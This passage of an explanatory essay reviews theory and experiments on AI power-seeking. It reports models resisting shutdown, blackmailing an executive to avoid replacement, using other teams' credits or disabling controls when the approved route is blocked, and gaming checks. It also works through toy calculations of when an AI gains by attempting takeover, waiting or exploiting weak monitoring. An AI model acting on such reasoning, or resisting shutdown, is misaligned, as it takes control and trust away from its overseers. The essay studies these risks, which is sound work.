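| Content with all but one outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The contented agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. If it removes the third, it is certain to be satisfied, but if it boosts one of the good outcomes, it still has a 1/5 chance of getting the third. The agent that wants only one outcome has a 1/2 chance of getting it if it removes one of the others, and a 3/5 chance if it boosts the one it wants.

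Tarsney considers measuring power with a single number, found by taking the highest probability the agent can give each set of outcomes and averaging the results. Removing scores about 0.69 and boosting 0.65, so removing gives more power by this measure. Yet an agent that wants only one outcome will always choose boosting.

For agents between these extremes, the better option depends on how much they value their second choice. If the outcomes are worth 1, m and 0, removing the worst gives (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removing is better when m is above 1/3. If utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, two-thirds of agents would choose to remove an outcome. Nobody knows whether the goals of trained systems are distributed in a similar way.

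The disagreement disappears for an agent with absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because then both kinds of agent get a utility of 1. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available probabilities make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless their prospects without it are already very good or pursuing it would require giving up a great deal. It may predict little in a world with many rivals, where even the strongest agent can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

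Tarsney leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept any topping that anyone suggested, each of them would have absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. If they wanted different toppings and wouldn't defer, one person's power would limit everyone else's. Similarly, an AI system would have less reason to disempower people who would let it do what it wanted anyway.

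### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow, like Thorstad, distinguishes between power being useful and agents pursuing it. Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if its desires were random. Each complete way the world could turn out satisfies Sia to some degree. These degrees are independent of one another, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it.

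Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, no matter how many results each might have. This generalizes the earlier point about Pac-Man and the lottery over final boards. But Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or can make further choices later.

One is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act is an average of Sia's desires for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and averages vary less than single draws. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation for an act A is

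$$\sigma_A=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to the world W. An act with one certain result has a standard deviation of σ, and an act with four equally likely results has σ/2. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia has two acts with certain results and one with four equally likely results, the uncertain act is best about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent.

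Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it is sure to choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two results it now prefers, a or b with its current desires. If it changes them, it gets a third result, a with the new desires. When the values it now assigns to the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. This may be right, but Sia judges both futures by the desires it has when deciding whether to change them, and an agent that works like this will often keep its desires whether or not it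 would be irrational to drop them.

The remaining bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later, for the same reason that the car on the one-way street usually drives on. If Sia can take only one of five prizes, offered one a day, it waits on the first day four times out of five.

Gallow argues that these biases fall well short of seeking power over humans. New technology and greater intelligence have unpredictable effects, so a bias against leaving things to chance may count against pursuing them. A plan to exterminate humanity might depend on how people responded, which is also hard to predict. Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

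Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. With random desires, Sia will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. However, this depends on treating "alive after one round" and "alive after two rounds" as unrelated outcomes that Sia might value quite differently. A machine with work to do would presumably care about being able to do it, not about how many rounds it had played. Like Thorstad's Dreamland, the example gives us more reason to avoid modelling agents with random desires than to think real agents would be careless about survival.

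Much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney also comes from how they describe outcomes. Gallow's description of a world includes what Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world, and the options after survival never include being dead. Tarsney allows different routes to the same outcome, so an agent that survives can have every lottery that a destroyed agent has. Tarsney's approach suits an agent that cares only about the end result, while Gallow's also allows for an agent that cares about how it got there as well. Neither claims that real systems have random goals, and Gallow says it will take empirical work to find out what desires future systems are likely to have.

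### Conditions on a particular system

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, starts from a particular system instead of a distribution of goals. Carlsmith calls it "going rogue" when an AI seeks power in harmful ways that nobody intended, and lists what has to be in place before a system would do this as a means to something else:

| Type | Condition | What it requires |
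|---|---|---|
| Agency | Agentic planning | The system can search for plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out |
| Agency | Planning-driven behaviour | In the case at hand, this planning determines what the system does |
| Agency | Adequate execution coherence | The system follows through on its plan and doesn't drift to other priorities |
| Agency | Consideration of rogue options | The plans it considers include one for going rogue |
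| Motivation | Consequentialism | Some part of its motivation concerns outcomes in the world |
| Motivation | Adequate time horizon | It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain the power and use it |
| Incentives | Going rogue is rational overall | Given all its options and motives, going rogue is better than the alternatives |

A system may not meet every one of these conditions. A language model may write a good business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. People who resolve to go to the gym every day have a plan but may lack the coherence to carry it out. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

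The condition that a system considers rogue options can fail in a safer or a more dangerous way. An employee who has never thought of embezzling might reject the idea at once if it occurred to them, or might have no scruples and like it. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second case, because people would then be counting on a superintelligent system to keep missing a plan that served its own ends.

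In February 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents already had agentic planning, planning-driven behaviour, execution coherence and consequentialism, at least in weak forms. It was harder to judge whether they considered rogue options or had a long enough time horizon. Carlsmith expected future systems to meet all six agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because companies want AI that can run a business or carry out a week-long project. But many useful tasks are short, and Carlsmith saw no strong commercial reason to build systems with goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system might still acquire such goals by accident, for example by learning a version of "harmlessness" that included preventing harm in the distant future.

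The list doesn't cover every route to power-seeking. A system that valued power for its own sake, like the power-hungry personality that Amodei worries about, would not need another goal to give it a reason to seek power. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but sets it aside, because the argument for it depends on how training forms particular motives rather than on instrumental convergence.

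Carlsmith spends most of the essay on incentives, which he says he left too vague in earlier work, including a 2021 report that estimated the probability of a catastrophe. He gives the example of an employee who thinks that if she hacked into her company's payment system, she would have an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. In Carlsmith's terms, whether she tries depends on her satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants the money in those circumstances), inhibition (how much she minds lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

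### When is an attempt worth the risk?

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose a system values success at 1, failure at 0 and carrying on as it is at s. If its chance of success is p, the attempt has an expected utility of

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p.$$

An expected-utility maximiser therefore seeks power only when its chance of success, p, is greater than s. A fairly contented system with s = 0.6 needs a chance above 60 per cent, while a discontented one with s = 0.1 needs only a chance above 10 per cent.

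If the two systems become more capable but their goals stay the same, neither makes an attempt at a 5 per cent chance of success, the discontented one does at 30 per cent, and both do at 70 per cent. Observers could have learned little from the systems' good behaviour at the start about which one was discontented. Each system's decision also depends on its own estimate of its chances, which Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes is reasonably accurate. An overconfident system might try too early and fail, which would at least give people a warning.

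The coffee robot fits the same pattern. It would leave its off switch alone if locking the switch carried more than about a 5 per cent risk of destruction, because it can already deliver most of its coffees without interfering with anything and so has little to gain.

Failure may not be worth exactly 0, and a system may object to the attempt itself. Let f be the value of failure and c a fixed cost for doing something the system is averse to, such as lying. The attempt is then worth making when

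$$p>\frac{s+c-f}{1-f}.$$

With f = 0, an aversion of 0.3 raises the required chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent for the contented system and from 10 to 40 per cent for the discontented one. An aversion of 0.5 stops the contented system from trying, since it would need a chance of success above 110 per cent. The discontented system would still try if its chance of success were above 60 per cent.

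A system that is averse to one method of gaining power may just use another. Suppose success is worth 1 to the system. A plan that involves lying has an 80 per cent chance of success, but the system's dislike of lying lowers the plan's value by 0.5, to 0.3. An honest plan has a 50 per cent chance of success and so is worth 0.5. The discontented system therefore still seeks power, using the honest plan. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously but thinks it may be manageable if developers have good control over a system's inhibitions. They could rule out lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else that people would object to at the time, which would block most ways of gaining power.

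Weaker monitoring raises the value of failure, f. Suppose people notice only one failed attempt in ten, and the system otherwise carries on as before. For the contented system, f is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and with no aversion the required chance of success drops from 60 per cent to about 13 per cent. Even a contented system therefore has reason to make attempts that will probably fail, if failures usually go unnoticed.

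A system may also do better by waiting. If its chance of success is 30 per cent now and will be 70 per cent next year, and there is a 20 per cent risk that its developers replace it before then, waiting gives it a 56 per cent chance overall. So a discontented system might wait even though its chance of success already exceeds its threshold. If it were certain that its developers would replace it next week, it would have reason to act now.

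Tarsney suggests calculating how often an agent with random goals would seek power when its chance of success was limited and failure would leave it much worse off. In a toy version, success lets the agent choose the best of nine outcomes, doing nothing leads to a tenth, and all ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If failure leads to an eleventh outcome drawn in the same way, the agent seeks power with probability 0.5 + 0.4p, where p is its chance of success. That is 54 per cent when p is 10 per cent. If failure always has utility 0, the probability is 0.9p, which is 9 per cent for the same p. When p is 90 per cent, the two figures are 86 and 81 per cent, so how bad failure is matters much less when success is likely.

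### Making cooperation worth more

People can also try to make cooperation more rewarding for a system. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that even a misaligned system would accept a modest payment instead of gambling on a rebellion. Such a system would, for example, choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

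They recommend a form called constant absolute risk aversion. As Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, apply it, the utility of x dollars is

$$u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}.$$

With this function, a 50 per cent chance of $100 is worth the same as about $38 for certain, and extra money soon adds almost no value. On a scale where $0 has a value of 0 and unlimited wealth has a value of 1, $500 has a value of about 0.993. Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of receiving $500 if it cooperates, and would get either a billion dollars or nothing if it rebels. The risk-averse system rebels only if its chance of success is above about 94 per cent. A risk-neutral system, which maximises expected dollars, rebels if the chance is better than about one in two million.

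This explains Thornley and MacAskill's rule of thumb that such a system would cooperate when it thought payment was more likely than a successful rebellion. They say the rule won't protect against a system that is nearly certain to win. The rule also requires the system to believe that people will pay, and a system that accepts payment today may still rebel later if its chances improve. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. Thorstad puts more weight on the fact that most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it. Developers would want to know which explanation is right, because they wouldn't need to pay a system that doesn't want power.

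Dhoot and colleagues tested whether training can produce this attitude. They wrote first-person descriptions of a character that is "risk-averse, not timid" and trained four open models to behave as if they had been given the descriptions. Google's two Gemma models took on the character more readily than Alibaba's two Qwen models. The risk aversion often carried over to kinds of questions not used in training, but the larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down bets it should have accepted. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, a side effect that could be useful in a system that people don't want to plan far ahead. The tests used hypothetical choices, so they don't show what a model would do with a real opportunity to gain power.

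### Systems that are almost certain to succeed

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover makes the incentives look simpler than they usually are because it imagines a system with a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead over everyone else to dominate the world. If such a system can take over easily and in many different ways, it has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids its inhibitions. In the illustration, p is close to 1 and c is close to 0, so even a weak reason to want power is enough for the system to make the attempt, unless its present situation is almost as good as success. For less powerful systems, Carlsmith thinks we have to look at the details of their options and motives.

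Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have a dominant advantage if progress were very fast. But other AI systems, only somewhat weaker, would already exist, and developers could use some of them to watch it and to secure the computers it ran on. This would lower its chance of gaining power, but people would then depend on those other systems too. In what Carlsmith calls a "global vulnerability condition", people keep control only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. He expects this condition to be much harder to avoid than a single dominant system.

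Systems that have to act together need a way to coordinate, and if they want different things, each gets a smaller share of whatever they gain. But they don't always need to communicate. A war or a natural disaster could improve many systems' chances of gaining power at once, and each might then have reason to seek power on its own, even though its goals hadn't changed.

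## What have tests of language models shown?

Researchers can't directly measure how contented a trained model is or how much it minds breaking a rule. They can put it in a situation where staying on or taking extra resources would help it finish a task, and count how often it does either. They still have to explain why it does. A model that carries on after an order to stop may have an instrumental reason, namely that stopping would leave the job undone. But it may just be obeying an earlier instruction to finish, or doubt that the order is genuine. Clearer instructions should stop the behaviour if the cause is confusion, but if the reason is instrumental, they might work only until a situation comes up that nobody foresaw.

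### Orders to stop work

The newest test is from October. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point and added an order to stop. They then gave the result to a model as its own history and looked at what it did next. The recordings covered 50 bug-fixing tasks, 50 tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer, and 50 real sessions between developers and a coding assistant. Combining these 150 recordings with six wordings of the order, ten places to insert it and seven models gave 63,000 tests.

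An unexpected order to stop may be an attack, since outsiders can hide instructions in the files an agent reads. Biyani and colleagues therefore let the models check a digital signature to see whether the order came from the trusted operator. Under these conditions the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the developer sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they planted a false order in the task's data, where the right response is to ignore it. The results for the command-line tasks were:

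| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

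Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned orders, none of the orders it could check, and all but one of the planted false orders. This looks more like caution about orders from strangers than a tendency to keep itself running. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed far more orders, including the false ones. The comparison between unsigned and checkable orders is imperfect, because the tests without a signature check also named no trusted operator and tried each order at only one point in each recording. In 77 per cent of the failures in those tests, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

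Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. These failures made up about 0.9 per cent of all responses in those sessions, and the share was lower in the other two settings. Kimi, for example, confirmed one order and then asked for a delay because its fix was finished but not yet submitted. Other cases look like slips. Of the developer-session failures that the researchers classified by stated reason, 18.5 per cent were cases where the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

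If an agent's reason for carrying on is instrumental, cancelling the task should remove that reason. The one order of the six that told the agent the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes produced the fewest failures in all three settings. This result fits the instrumental explanation only loosely, because wording also matters. In the tests without a signature check, the order that worked best came from a "human overseer" and left the task in place.

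Failure rates also depended on when the order to stop arrived. In the bug-fixing tasks, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where models more often claimed to be nearly finished. In the command-line tasks, Qwen's failures instead fell from 21.6 per cent to 2.9 per cent, mostly because it called the order suspicious less often. So the same failure to stop probably has different causes in different models. Failing to stop is also milder than locking an off switch, since Biyani and colleagues counted any response in which the model delayed, refused or carried on working.

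### When the permitted route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closer to testing whether usefulness causes the behaviour. It uses seven office-like tasks for an agent working at a computer. In one, a team is about to run out of credit for its cloud services. The agent can cut the team's usage and request an extension, or it can take a shortcut and use another team's credits without the approval that company policy requires. In other tasks, the shortcut is to disable the controls that are about to end a training run, or to keep a machine running past its scheduled shutdown. The prompt does not mention the shortcut.

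Each task came in eight versions that differed in one respect at a time, and ten models attempted every version three times. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17 per cent of their attempts, together accounting for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 attempts. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. In another pair of versions, the rules allowed the shortcut, and the models used it about 8 per cent of the time when it helped with the task and about 0.5 per cent of the time when it didn't. This last comparison is the best evidence so far that models take such shortcuts because the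 shortcuts are useful, since both versions allowed the shortcut and only its usefulness changed.

In Carlsmith's terms, closing the official route reduces what a model gains by behaving. Models still responded differently. When the team was 500 credits short and had no approved way to get them, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

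Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of long-range planning against anyone. In 74 of the 83 cases their review confirmed as shortcuts taken to complete the task, the model had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18 attempts with the official route blocked, and in 4 of 18 after the researchers added a reminder of the policy. Giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck had the same effect. Several of the shortcuts, such as submitting a job from someone else's account, also fall far short of power over humans.

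Rates were similarly low in a test that always left the models an honest way to complete the task. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer through 2,800 tasks. For instance, a model asked to create a restricted account for an auditor might also give itself full control of the machine. Some versions threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the checks on its work. Other models judged the transcripts but tended to flag too much, so the researchers used human labels to correct the totals. Each model's corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5 per cent.

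When Azarm and colleagues explicitly prompted the models to seek power, the judges caught every case. The low rates therefore aren't due to the judges missing blatant attempts, though subtle ones might be harder to spot. The models had other, more pronounced faults, including gaming the checks on their work and resisting changes to their goals. Bostrom's list of convergent aims includes resisting such changes, but the benchmark classes it separately from power-seeking.

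### The shutdown script

The best-known experiment on shutdown is from 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by changing the script. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the design.

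*Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that some models resisted shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. In October 2025 Palisade strengthened the instruction so that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), resistance then fell but didn't disappear in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues, however, that most of the findings for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

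Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why models did this. They used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if its very next action was the request that triggered the shutdown. Trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 1,000 attempts at each version, the results were:

| Instructions and timing | Complied |
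|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 attempts each. The team concluded that the models had faced two conflicting instructions without a clear order of priority. Gemini's written reasoning supported this. In a third of the failures without an advance instruction, it raised the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. With the simple instruction to allow shutdown, that share rose to 89 per cent, though there were far fewer failures.

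This is good evidence against the idea that these models valued survival for its own sake, but weaker evidence against an instrumental reason for resisting shutdown. The coffee robot has no reason to disable its off switch once it has delivered the coffee, and Gemini likewise stopped resisting when the shutdown came after its work. Palisade's researchers agreed that the resistance came mainly from a drive to complete the task and said they had never attributed it to a survival instinct. But they disputed how reliably the instruction that worked for DeepMind prevents resistance, because it hadn't eliminated resistance in their own tests.

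Commentators also disagreed about what the successful instruction implied. One critic thought the models had seen that avoiding shutdown was useful and had merely given more weight to an explicit order. If so, developers would have to forbid each harmful shortcut separately, and they can't list them all. Someone on the DeepMind side replied that much of the danger would go away if developers could state priorities in plain language and have a model respect them. That reply is persuasive if the model also respects those priorities in cases the instructions didn't mention. The maths test can't show whether models do, because the instruction that worked described the exact conflict the model was about to face.

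Newer models have done better on related tests, at least when they know who is giving the order. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with a signature check, Grok 4.6 failed to stop at most 0.4 per cent of the time in each of the three settings. The two experiments are too different to compare this directly with Grok 4's 90 per cent, but it would be a mistake to use the older figure to describe current systems.

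### Blackmail and replacement

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, also from 2025, a model worked for a fictional company and read its emails. It learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the shutdown. The main version of the scenario left the model no other way to achieve its assigned goal.

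The blackmail looks instrumental, but a variation of the test makes that explanation less certain. Anthropic removed the assigned goal and told the models that their replacement would share their aims, yet most still resorted to blackmail. An agent that cares only about the outcome has little reason to resist a successor that would pursue the same outcome more effectively. Some models doubted that the replacement shared their aims, some reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. Explicit warnings in the prompt didn't eliminate the blackmail.

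One possible cause is imitation, since human writing is full of characters who fight for their lives. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to preserve other models, and suggested that they may be copying the human instinct to protect others or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). A theorem about an agent's own options does little to explain such behaviour, unless the other model is useful to the first.

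*Existential Indifference* describes a neater way to test for bias in favour of oneself. A model has to decide whether to upgrade some software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. It shows bias if it invents switching costs when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. Only the role changes, so a sincere belief that upgrades are expensive can't explain the difference. However, showing biased judgement is very different from acting to prevent a shutdown.

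### Does reinforcement learning make models seek reward or power?

Turner and Tadepalli expected a tendency to seek power to appear as training methods became better at producing results, so the effect of reinforcement learning is especially relevant. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning for results with models trained on human feedback. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe its benchmark as narrow and say it measures a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do. A difference between two models could also come from something else in their training, so comparing versions of the same model is more informative.

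Ethan Perez and colleagues made some comparisons of that kind in 2023 with questionnaires. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises their finding that models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. The 2026 paper also reports an experiment in which a small model chooses between staying on and stopping in invented scenarios, and it cautions that choosing to stay on doesn't demonstrate an aim of self-preservation. The same caution applies to the questionnaires, because a model may give the answer a fictional AI would give, which doesn't show what it would do with access to its own off switch.

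The experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 is a much more careful study of how one model changes in training. Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether a model does what its grader rewards or what its users and developers want. The two normally coincide, so they had to change what the model believed. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader preferred one thing and the developers another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy does a certain thing, the measure is

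$$R(\text{grader wants it, developers don't})-R(\text{developers want it, grader doesn't}).$$

A positive result means the model sides with its grader. The reversal is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

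Many of the tests used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. On average across 14 coding tests, versions of o3 from later in the training run sided more with the grader, while their sensitivity to disagreements between other parties changed comparatively little. In a test with more at stake, the model could finish a task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. An early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, a gap of 78 points.

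All of these versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues also restrict their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. For those tasks, the result is strong because the two copies differed only in what the documents had taught them about what each party wanted.

This result is about reward-seeking, though. Neither quotation marks nor a broken promise gave the model more resources or made it harder to switch off. A model that wants its grader's approval would shut down at once if it thought the grader rewarded shutting down. The result would be relevant to power-seeking if such models tried to control the grader, or if they sought approval only to gain influence later, but we can't tell from the measure why a model wants approval. A further test would have to offer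 the model a lasting gain in access or resources that the grader neither rewarded nor noticed.

### A warning from ape language research

In the 1970s, researchers believed they were teaching chimpanzees to use language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which people took as a new phrase. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. All of them worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which takes the risk seriously.

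Summerfield and colleagues complain that striking anecdotes spread more widely than the facts behind them. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a CAPTCHA, but rarely add that a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. Experiments also lacked suitable comparisons. In one study of models that cheated at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad moves.

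They argue that the shutdown tests seem alarming mostly because of the cover story. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and also learns that another is better. Nobody is alarmed if it wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues consider a model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down to be formally the same. They also object to the blackmail scenario, whose designers had closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They see the model as playing a role, much as an actor might play a gangster, and they don't think such role-play tells us much about how a model behaves elsewhere.

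An order to stop conflicts with almost any unfinished task, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom singled out survival. The dessert comparison leaves this out, since a choice between two desserts creates a conflict only if someone sets it up. The point about actors is also less reassuring when the actor has real tools. If a model with access to a company's computers starts playing a rebellious machine, the company suffers the damage whether or not the model meant it.

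The demand for better experiments was fair, and some later studies have met it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time and avoided fictional characters. Højmark and colleagues first tried their method on models trained to please a known party, to check that it gave the right answer. These studies have found effects that can't be dismissed as anecdotes, but they have mostly found lower rates of misbehaviour than the dramatic scenarios of 2025 did. This suggests that Summerfield and colleagues were right to doubt that those scenarios showed how often models would misbehave in ordinary use.

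A newer difficulty is that models often recognise tests. During its automated audits, Anthropic examines internal signals to see whether a model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this makes the models behave better or worse. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 clear mentions of testing in their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Building tests from real developer sessions, as Biyani and colleagues did, helps because independent judges found these tests much harder to recognise than ones built from benchmarks.

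In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", having previously called it "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests.

### What would count for or against the theorems?

Experiments on language models can test the further claim that trained systems with many different goals will avoid shutdown because it would stop them from achieving those goals, but they can't refute a proof about optimal policies. The existing tests are poorly suited to testing that claim. The theorems are about how many different goals favor avoiding shutdown, while the tests mostly give every model the same kind of goal, finishing the task, and vary the model or the wording.

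A closer test would train many copies of one model to bring about different outcomes, swapping the rewards between copies. Each copy would then face a new situation where it could shut down or carry on, with no instruction either way. Suppose a copy that carried on could reach nine outcomes, and shutting down led to a tenth. If Turner and Tadepalli's conditions held for this kind of training, at least nine times as many copies should favour carrying on as favour shutting down. If half the copies shut down however many outcomes were available, or if nearly all did, that would be evidence against applying the theorem to such systems. The researchers would also have to check that the copies had learned different goals and could reach the outcomes. Otherwise, a negative result might only mean that the training had failed.

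If a model resists shutdown, Højmark and colleagues' method could help show why. Researchers could teach one copy of the model that its work is lost when it shuts down, and another that a colleague always finishes the work. If the reason is instrumental, the first copy should resist more. If both resisted equally, imitation or a learned attachment to staying on would be a better explanation, as it may be for the models that blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced by a like-minded successor.

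Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The low rates in *ShutdownMod* come from models that were explicitly told to stop, and companies train their models to follow instructions. These rates show that obedience usually outweighs whatever reason a model has to continue, but not how strong that reason is. A negative result would be more informative if the models demonstrably planned ahead, predicted that shutdown would keep them from achieving their goal, and could easily prevent it, yet allowed it without being told to, whatever their goal was. Even then, the result would apply only to the opportunities in the test, so researchers would need to repeat the test as models become more capable and people give them more access.

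## How capable and how widely trusted are AI agents now?

If an AI agent had a reason to seek power, how much it could gain would depend on how long a task it can finish without help, whether it can obtain access and resources that nobody gave it, and whether it can improve AI systems, including itself. It would also depend on the permissions people give it. A company that connects an agent to its payment system gives it some power without testing any of these skills. Researchers have studied task length more carefully than the other factors.

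### Measuring ability in human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious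 runs for cheating.

METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. It can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

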